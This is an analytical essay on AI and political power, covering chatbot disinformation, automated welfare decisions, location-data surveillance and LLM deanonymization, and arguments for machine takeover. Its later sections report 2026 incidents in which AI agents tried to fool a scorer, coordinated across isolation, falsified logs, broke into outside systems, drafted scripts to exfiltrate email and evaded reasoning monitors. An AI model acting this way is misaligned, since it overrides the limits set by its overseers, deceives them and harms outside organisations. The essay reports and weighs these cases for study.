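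Outsiders can also try to change chatbots' answers. Schneier on Security's *Algorithms Are Coming for Democracy* predicted in December 2024 that disinformation would increasingly target machines. A few months later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the "Pravda" network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of its tests. Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots with different questions and found such claims in only 5% of responses. The researchers thought chatbots cited the network mainly when they could find little else on a subject. If so, an obscure local candidate is an easier target than a president, because a few dozen web pages could fill the gap.

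### When governments automate decisions

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures only for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. The formula spread those earnings evenly across the year, giving them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they appeared to have claimed too much. The government then expected them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that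 the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The calculation was simple division and involved no AI. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is more complicated, because the tax authority did use a learning algorithm. From 2013, the algorithm gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

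The algorithm helped decide whom officials investigated, and it made discrimination worse. But families were ruined mostly by a rule that people applied. If parents had made a small mistake or failed to pay part of their own contribution, officials could demand back the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A perfectly fair algorithm would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it selected would have faced the same demands.

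Governments still make this kind of mistake. In 2025, Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had emigrated. The records were incomplete. Some families in Northern Ireland, for example, had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where no British official recorded their return. After the Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, reported on these cases, the authority apologised and began a review. It had matched two sets of records and treated a missing entry as evidence of emigration, a method that doesn't require AI.

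Counting all of these harms as harms of AI would therefore be misleading. A comparison of present damage from AI with the risk of takeover should leave out Robodebt and include only part of the Dutch scandal. A requirement to check the law and the payslips before demanding money would have prevented Robodebt, but a ban on machine learning would not have. Both cases are still relevant to AI because they show what happens when an agency acts on a computer's output and makes the citizen disprove it. In their essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect agencies to add AI to systems that are already algorithmic. If agencies do, officials may find the resulting decisions harder to explain than Robodebt's division by 26.

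### Measured effects and inferred power

The measured effects are fairly specific. X's algorithm moved some users' opinions within seven weeks in 2023, and reordering hostile posts changed users' feelings about the other party by about two points. Auditors have counted chatbots' mistakes, and courts and inquiries have counted unlawful debts. None of the feed experiments measured votes, and no comparable experiment has tested how years of ordinary chatbot use affect people's politics.

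The claim that a platform's owner can swing an election is an inference from these results and from the owner's control over the software. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok, and he endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment on X's algorithm. The feed's slant could have come from predicting what people would click rather than from Musk. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought it. Musk could still tilt the feed deliberately. Outsiders might spot a crude change because X now publishes its weights, but they would have to run the experiment again to find out how the change affected voters.

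## What political power comes from commercial data networks?

The owner of a platform such as X learns a lot about the people who use it. Police forces and political campaigns can buy similar information from apps, advertising exchanges and data brokers. They can use it to decide whom to persuade, or to find out where someone sleeps, works and protests. The evidence for its use in tracking people is much better than the evidence for its use in persuasion.

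### From a weather app to a police computer

Suppose a woman called Ana checks the weather on her phone while she waits outside a clinic. The app has her location because she shares it to get the forecast. While the page loads, the app auctions an ad space through a process called *real-time bidding*. An exchange sends a description of the space and of Ana to dozens of possible advertisers, their software bids, and the winner's ad appears, all in less than a second.

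No fixed rules determine what the description contains. An invented example might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Advertising ID | A long code that stands for Ana's phone |
| Time | 8:52 on 3 March |
| Location | Latitude and longitude of the clinic's entrance |
| App | A weather app |
| Device | A Samsung phone set to Spanish |

Apple and Google assign the advertising ID so that advertisers can recognise the same phone in different apps.

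Every bidder in the auction receives the record, including those that lose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection regulator, has noted that little prevents the losers from keeping it. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia, kept records from auctions it lost, although the exchanges prohibited this. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC targets Mobilewalla over use of real-time bidding location data*, about 60% of the broker's location data between 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions. Mobilewalla also bought data, including phone numbers, from other brokers. In 2020 it published an analysis of people who had attended protests over the police killing of George Floyd, including estimates of their race.

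In January 2025 the FTC banned Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose except bidding. It had never before alleged that this practice was unfair. But the order applies to only one company, and Ana's record can also leave her phone through other companies' code, which developers often build into their apps to add functions or earn money. This code, called a *software development kit* (SDK), can send her location straight to the company that wrote it.

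At the end of the chain, surveillance companies buy such records and sell police tools for searching them. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) examines one of these tools using contracts, leaked sales documents and public records. Webloc's customers can draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and track where else those phones went, going back up to three years. According to a 2021 sales document, it covered 500 million devices. Penlink, the American company that now sells Webloc, told Citizen Lab that its suppliers get users' consent through SDKs and filter out sensitive places. Even if they do, someone who agrees to share her location with a weather app probably doesn't expect the police to see it.

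### How a record without a name leads to a person

The table doesn't include Ana's name, but a phone that spends most nights at one house and most weekdays at one school probably belongs to someone who lives at that house and works at that school. The 2021 sales document recommends this method. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used a similar one when they searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and found that the phones returned to the same apartment after each crime.

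In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A record singled out this way may not include a name, but an employer with access to the data who already knew where an employee had been at four times could use them to find that person's record and see where else the phone had been recorded. Many companies also link advertising IDs directly to names, addresses and phone numbers.

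The industry admits that much of its location data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that these errors don't matter for targeted surveillance as long as the target's phone is somewhere in the data. That may be true for an investigator who checks every lead, but the errors matter a great deal to a bystander whose phone is wrongly placed at a crime scene.

### What AI adds

Little of this requires AI. Finding the phones in a chosen area is an ordinary database search. AI helps more with inferring traits that people never stated, joining records that share no identifier, and searching more material than analysts could read.

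Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used a statistical model to infer people's traits from their Facebook likes. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which about 85% of the time. To train it, they needed data on thousands of people whose traits they already knew. A modern language model can make such guesses from ordinary writing without special training. For example, it can guess that someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

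In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer traits such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the correct answer about 95% of the time. The models worked 240 times faster than human readers, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. However, people had supplied the "correct" answers by reading the profiles, so the test doesn't show that a model can identify traits a careful reader couldn't work out, such as the income of someone who never hints at it.

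Newer research has moved from guessing people's traits to identifying them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person, for instance on the forum Hacker News and the professional network LinkedIn. When they required nine in ten proposed matches to be right, their best method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed those links before the test. But people who want to stay anonymous probably reveal less about themselves, so they may be harder to identify.

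Commercial tools already include some of these functions. Webloc is an add-on to Tangles, Penlink's system for monitoring social media. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026), Tangles can try to identify faces, classify the sentiment of a post and put accounts on a watch list. This doesn't establish how accurate Tangles is, and software that misclassifies a sarcastic post as a threat could put the wrong person on the list.

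### What Cambridge Analytica did, and what nobody has shown

The best-known political use of personal data was by Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used Facebook data to predict American voters' personalities. The data came from the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, who in 2014 persuaded about 270,000 Facebook users to take a personality test through an app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, and it later estimated that the app had affected up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked on the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. In 2019 the FTC found that the firm had deceived the app's users.

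The misuse of data is well established, but nobody has measured an effect on votes. Much of the evidence for the firm's power came from its sales pitches. Trump's campaign officials said they had relied on the Republican Party's data instead. Britain's data-protection regulator, which seized the firm's computers, concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common techniques. It also found that some of the firm's staff worried that its public claims overstated what it could do.

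A campaign's choice of audience may matter more than its messages, since the experiments on chatbots found that personal details made arguments only slightly more persuasive. Suppose a campaign can afford to phone 100,000 voters, and 5% of the electorate is open to persuasion. If it phones people at random, it will reach about 5,000 persuadable voters. If it uses its data to build a list on which 10% are persuadable, it will reach 10,000 with the same argument.

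*The Complexities of AI for Social Good* (Auliya, Kudina and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch foundation that over 70 political parties hired. The foundation combined polls with municipal and other data to describe groups of about 35 people instead of 1,200. This shows that campaigns can target smaller groups, but not that they find more persuadable voters. Predicting whom someone supports is easier than predicting whether a phone call would change their mind. The political scientist Eitan Hersh found in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that American campaigns relied mainly on public records, such as party registration and voting history, and that commercial data added little to them.

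Auliya and colleagues also discuss a white paper that doubts AI-assisted targeting would be used to manipulate voters in the United States, partly because opponents and journalists could expose it. They reply that a candidate who controls the media and the election authorities would have less to fear from exposure. This plausibly explains why such a candidate might try the targeting, but it doesn't show whether it would work.

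### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of someone's location records from a phone company, so they generally need a warrant. In June 2026, *Chatrie* extended that protection to location history held by Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

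In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) explains that neither decision settled whether the government may buy them. Police who want Ana's location history from Google now have to persuade a judge, but an agency that buys a similar record from a broker might not ask one. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies that had considered the question thought such purchases were a valid way around the Constitution's restrictions.

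Immigration agencies have done this for years. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* is based on an internal document about a 2019–2021 Customs and Border Protection (CBP) trial that used data from ad auctions. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that CBP, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought location data from another broker, Venntel, and used it to identify immigrants whom officers later arrested.

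In 2023 an internal Department of Homeland Security report found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law when buying phone location data. ICE said it had stopped using the data late that year. In September 2025 it bought one-year licences for Tangles and Webloc, worth up to $2.3 million. In January 2026 it asked advertising companies what else they could offer, although SC Media's *ICE seeks ad tech data for investigations, raises privacy concerns* describes this as market research and not a request for bids. Two months later, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into the purchases.

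Outsiders can't tell how much these tools achieve. Penlink says customers use them to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Los Angeles police ran 136 searches on the company's system in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, but those counts don't show how many searches helped solve a crime. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers whether they had seen Tangles mentioned in court records, and nobody gave an example. A civil-liberties lawyer concluded that the software was either a huge waste of money or something police were hiding from judges and defendants.

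The intelligence agencies have become slightly more open about buying commercial data. In September 2026 the office that oversees them published its first report on these purchases, with some figures on spending and sensitive data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same openness from federal police agencies.

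Some uses have been openly political. Tucson's police bought their system for sex-trafficking investigations but also used it to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. The Department of Homeland Security used Tangles to compile files on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland in 2020. A leaked training manual from that year used Black Lives Matter activists as sample targets. Two years later, after the presidency had changed parties, another manual explained how to target people who had protested on 6 January 2021, which suggests that either party can use the software when in office.

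The European Union has much stricter privacy rules than the United States, but they didn't prevent Hungary from buying Webloc. According to Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare, Hungarian domestic intelligence had used it since at least 2022. The government bought six more licences in March 2026, a few weeks before a national election. The agencies involved answered to the prime minister's cabinet office, and no court supervised their intelligence collection. Citizen Lab thinks EU law probably forbids apps from passing on personal data for such a purpose.

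In 2021, Citizen Lab and other investigators revealed that Hungary had used Pegasus, a program that breaks into phones, against journalists and opposition politicians. People who know the country's intelligence services told VSquare they feared Webloc would be used similarly. This history makes the fear reasonable, but neither investigation documented that Hungarian agencies had used Webloc against an opponent.

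### Conversations as advertising data

A location record can show that Ana visited a clinic, but she might tell a chatbot why. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and posts for them in most countries. The company said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It said ads would not affect answers or appear near sensitive topics such as politics, and that advertisers would not see conversations.

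These promises matter if the companies keep them, but advertisers can still learn about users without reading their conversations. If ChatGPT shows an ad for a divorce lawyer only to people discussing divorce, the lawyer can guess why someone clicked on it. Search ads have long had the same weakness, but chatbots collect more information because people explain their circumstances at length. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the ads, wrote in the New York Times that users had told chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She worried less about the first ads than about later pressure on the company to weaken its rules.

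Chatbot conversations can also reach data brokers without the chatbot companies selling them. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users, several of them advertised as privacy tools, were copying what people typed to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extensions' publisher was affiliated with a data broker. Koi's findings show that conversation data has entered the commercial market, but nobody has shown that a campaign or a police force has bought it.

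### Is this really a problem of AI?

Much of the abuse of personal data, like Robodebt, is not a harm of AI. Ad auctions, advertising IDs and data brokers all predate ChatGPT. Cambridge Analytica obtained its data because Facebook's rules were loose, and ICE can buy location records because American law doesn't clearly forbid it. A law that required a warrant for purchased data would protect Ana whether an AI model or a human analyst examined her record.

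Cheaper data analysis could let states watch people they previously lacked the staff to monitor. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, argues that surveillance once had a natural limit because states needed many informants, police and analysts to process what they collected. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million people.

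Suppose 10,000 people attend a protest, and an analyst needs an hour to review each protester's online posts. Reviewing everyone would take one analyst more than five years, so a police force would probably investigate only the organisers. Software that worked 240 times faster, like the models in the Reddit experiment, would finish in about 42 hours. If it wrongly labelled 5% of the protesters as dangerous, it would produce 500 false suspects.

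The reply is persuasive about cost, but the older law still matters. AI can't search location records that brokers weren't allowed to keep, so restricting the trade in data would also restrict what AI can do with it. Cheap analysis makes gaps in the law more dangerous, particularly for ordinary people whom nobody previously had time to watch.

Agencies would still need officers to question or arrest anyone the software found, but surveillance can change behaviour without an arrest. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance. Reading the articles was legal, and presumably very few readers had been visited by the police.

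## Why do some expect machine takeover, and what does the evidence show?

In a machine takeover, the aims of AI systems would prevail over everyone's. This differs from people using software for their own purposes, as police forces do when they buy location data and owners do when they bias a feed. Until recently, the case for expecting a takeover was almost entirely theoretical. In 2026, however, AI systems under test broke into real organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Researchers disagree about whether these break-ins are the start of what the theory predicts or a series of ordinary mistakes by AI companies.

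### The argument in five steps

In one hypothetical case, a company puts an AI system in charge of raising its profits. The system can spend money, hire contractors and write software, and it plans better than the managers who supervise it. Its training gave it the aim of raising the reported profit figure, which is not quite what the owners wanted. More money and computing power would help it do this, and being switched off would prevent it. So it gathers resources, copies itself to other computers and hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

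An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anybody. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes AI systems as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, but says a very capable tool with a badly specified task could still be extremely dangerous.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out a well-known version of the argument in six premises. Thorstad (2026) examines this version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The table divides the argument into five steps.

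| Step | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to outplan people | Systems that plan well in the real world, not only in tests | Progress that stalls well short of human planning |
| It acts with growing independence | Companies and governments that give it money, access and long tasks | Users who keep approving every important action |
| Training leaves some aims misaligned | Faults that training does not remove and tests do not reveal | More capable systems that follow people's intentions more reliably, even unobserved |
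| Those aims favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Aims strong enough to outweigh any concern for people | Capable systems that accept shutdown even when it ruins their task |
| Human checks fail | Systems that can evade monitoring and resist correction for good | Monitors that reliably stop systems more capable than themselves |

A takeover of this kind needs all five, so strong evidence against any one of them would be enough to reject the argument. (People might also hand over control gradually, which is a separate route.)

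Researchers have seen the third step on a small scale. In one experiment, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick, but it learned to stand the red brick on its end instead. This is *reward misspecification*, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. These mistakes were easy to spot, but a more capable system with bad aims would have a reason to hide them.

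### Would most goals lead to a grab for power?

The fourth step relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as having more resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

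In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources, are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents would probably seek them. The takeover argument needs a stronger claim, that AI systems would seek these things to the point of disempowering humanity. David Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system with some concern for people might likewise seek resources but stop far short of taking over.

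In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. Thorstad gives their definition of the power an agent has in a situation *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over possible goals of (best total reward achievable from *s* − reward in *s* itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting the reward in *s* leaves only what the agent can still gain, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give the agent at least as much power under most goals. They defined "most" by reassigning an agent's values among the possible outcomes in every way and counting the results.

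A simplified example shows how the counting works. An agent can switch itself off, or it can stay on and choose A or B. It values one of these three outcomes at 3, another at 2 and the last at 1. There are six ways to assign the values, and the agent does better by staying on in four of them.

Thorstad objects that the same method can prove something absurd. If we replace the "off" outcome with ten harmless ones that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep, there are twelve outcomes in total. If the agent values them all differently, its favourite is harmless in ten cases out of twelve, so the method implies that most agents would choose to do something harmless forever. One could reply that an intelligent agent would treat all ten as much the same as being off, but then counting options no longer predicts what it will do.

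Training also doesn't set values at random. A decent person could rob, blackmail or murder an old woman crossing the street, and most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour one of these crimes. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because the number of bad options is a poor guide to the chance of choosing one. This argument seems right, so the theorem does not show that takeover is likely. We need experiments and experience to learn whether training produces dangerous aims.

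Thorstad is optimistic about that question. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said no and gave sensible reasons. He thinks that systems with such a good grasp of morality are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. But answering a hypothetical question well is easier than behaving well when breaking the rules would help. OpenAI's agents faced that harder test in July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper.

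### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

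These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

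Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They also researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a discussion page on LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

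Words such as "trying" and "assumed" are shorthand for patterns in the agents' written reasoning and messages. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, has criticised commentators who go further and describe the agents as a series of "AI civilisations". Her criticism is compatible with the view that the behaviour was dangerous.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine what the agents under investigation later did to OpenAI's own systems. Russell claims in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that those agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

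Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or services, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. People did regain control, but the delay was a serious failure of human checks.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left internet access switched on. The models therefore did not need to break out of their test environment. One model attacked a real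 business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another compromised unrelated accounts before stopping.

Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which it had done the same. In that case, Britain's AI Security Institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A wrong setting can explain how a model reached the internet in the first three cases, but not in this one.

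IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This speeds up intervention, but someone still has to notice the problem first, which took days in July.

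In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays a report that agents apparently running on Google's Gemini probed a real website in October, after researchers had told them never to give up on an impossible task.

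The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above March's peak of 10.5. Publicity probably affects this count, because people report more incidents when they are looking for them.

### Breaking rules and seeking power

The July agents gained information and access because these would help them pass a test, which is instrumental convergence in a modest sense. They were like a student who breaks into an office to find out how the examiners mark, which is serious but isn't an attempt to run the university. No published account shows the agents storing up money or computing power for later use, or trying to keep lasting control over people. METR reports that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended.

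The incidents therefore support the second and third steps of the takeover argument and part of the fourth. They show that companies give agents enough independence to do damage, and that some agents will still break rules after training. They don't show the sustained pursuit of power that Thorstad's third claim requires. Perhaps the closest case came in December 2025, when researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model found that its agents had attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing power into money. Hindustan Times does not report what the agents would have done with the money.

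Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks the gap between cheating and takeover is smaller than it looks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), speaking only for herself, compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited the tests meant to check their work. After that jump, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that after another such jump, agents could keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. The group might then recruit newer models and disable the monitoring while the company handed more and more of its work to AI.

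The July agents did show the cooperation and concealment that Cotra's scenario needs. But although she read the evidence closely, her "more than 50%" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close takeover is. Patience may also be harder for agents to acquire than she expects, because agents that cooperate for a few days to fool a scorer would not necessarily spend months deceiving a company.

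### The precursors that were missing in 2025

A little over seven months before the attack, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, or deadly misalignment that people cannot fix, all of which the takeover argument requires. He thought their absence sixty years after I. J. Good's prediction should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe is near.

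His claim about strategic awareness fits later events least well. The July agents worked out how the scorer might judge them, divided up the work and tried to hide the evidence. Their plans lasted days and contained a basic mistake about the scorer, but it is hard to say they had no strategic awareness.

El Louadi was also too optimistic in saying that standard techniques were reducing misalignment by orders of magnitude every year. He could still be right that the problem is tractable. Companies have had only a few months to respond to these incidents, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation after the September breach.

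The claim about self-improvement has held up best. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is the first model it has released to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents coming close to a human technician at AI research, and the rating makes that hard to maintain. But the rating describes a model's capability, and doesn't show a model repeatedly redesigning itself without people.

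Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak even in 2025. He noted that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to about $250 billion since 2020, while yearly gains on the MMLU test had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. The test has a maximum score, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of that time no machine could have shown strategic awareness, whatever its aims.

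### Early warning or ordinary negligence?

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

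Several others see a failure of engineering or management. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has argued that basic precautions would have prevented the attack. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems will sooner or later produce. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests a simpler explanation than rogue agency, which is that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and hiding information helped them do it.

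OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". It said that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability.

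These accounts are largely compatible. Bonta and Khlaaf mostly explain who was responsible, while Cotra explains what the agents tended to do once they had the chance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training, impossible tasks and the coverage of its safeguards. The commenter's explanation also fits the takeover argument fairly well, because the profit-seeking system in the earlier example is likewise just trying very hard to complete its task.

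People who see the incidents as ordinary failures expect them to become rarer and milder as companies isolate their tests properly and stop setting impossible tasks. If the incidents were instead early forms of what the theory predicts, misbehaviour should become more ambitious as models improve, even at companies that have fixed those mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that could help settle the disagreement sooner, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

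OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups access to its models. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

People can also mistake ordinary computer failures for rogue AI. After computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry suspected that superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK reports that the causes appear to have been a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

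Misbehaviour may also become harder to find. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In December OpenAI acknowledged that a model can pass its safety tests and still behave differently in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Fewer incidents during testing would therefore be only weak evidence that the models had improved, unless incidents also fell where the models had no sign that anyone was checking.

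## How soon, and how likely, do forecasters think takeover is?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, predicted in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. That spring, the typical expert on a large forecasting panel did not expect even AGI until about 2050. Christiano and the panel disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they were also answering different questions.

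### Three dates that people merge

Forecasts about advanced AI often conflate the arrival of AGI, the automation of AI research, and takeover itself. Suppose that in 2029 an AI company no longer needs its human researchers, because its AI systems design and train their own successors. Those systems might still be worse than people at negotiating a contract, so AGI might not arrive until 2032. Takeover might follow in 2033, in 2060 or never, because it also requires systems that try to take control and people who fail to stop them. In principle, an AI system that excelled at hacking and deception could take control before any AI could do every office job.

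Takeover can be dated in more than one way. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from the time when AI systems are visibly in charge. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that such phrases are confusing because some people use them to mean extinction and others use them to mean a gradual loss of influence.

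### When might AGI and automated research arrive?

The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute counted a system as AGI only if companies could buy it, it outperformed 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date. Both dates assume that the panel does reach this agreement before 2100.

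The 2050 date is conditional, so if we treat the medians as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, or half of 80%. The definition also requires a system to be affordable and better than most tax accountants, but a system could be dangerous without being either, so 2050 is not the earliest date at which the panel's members think a takeover could happen.

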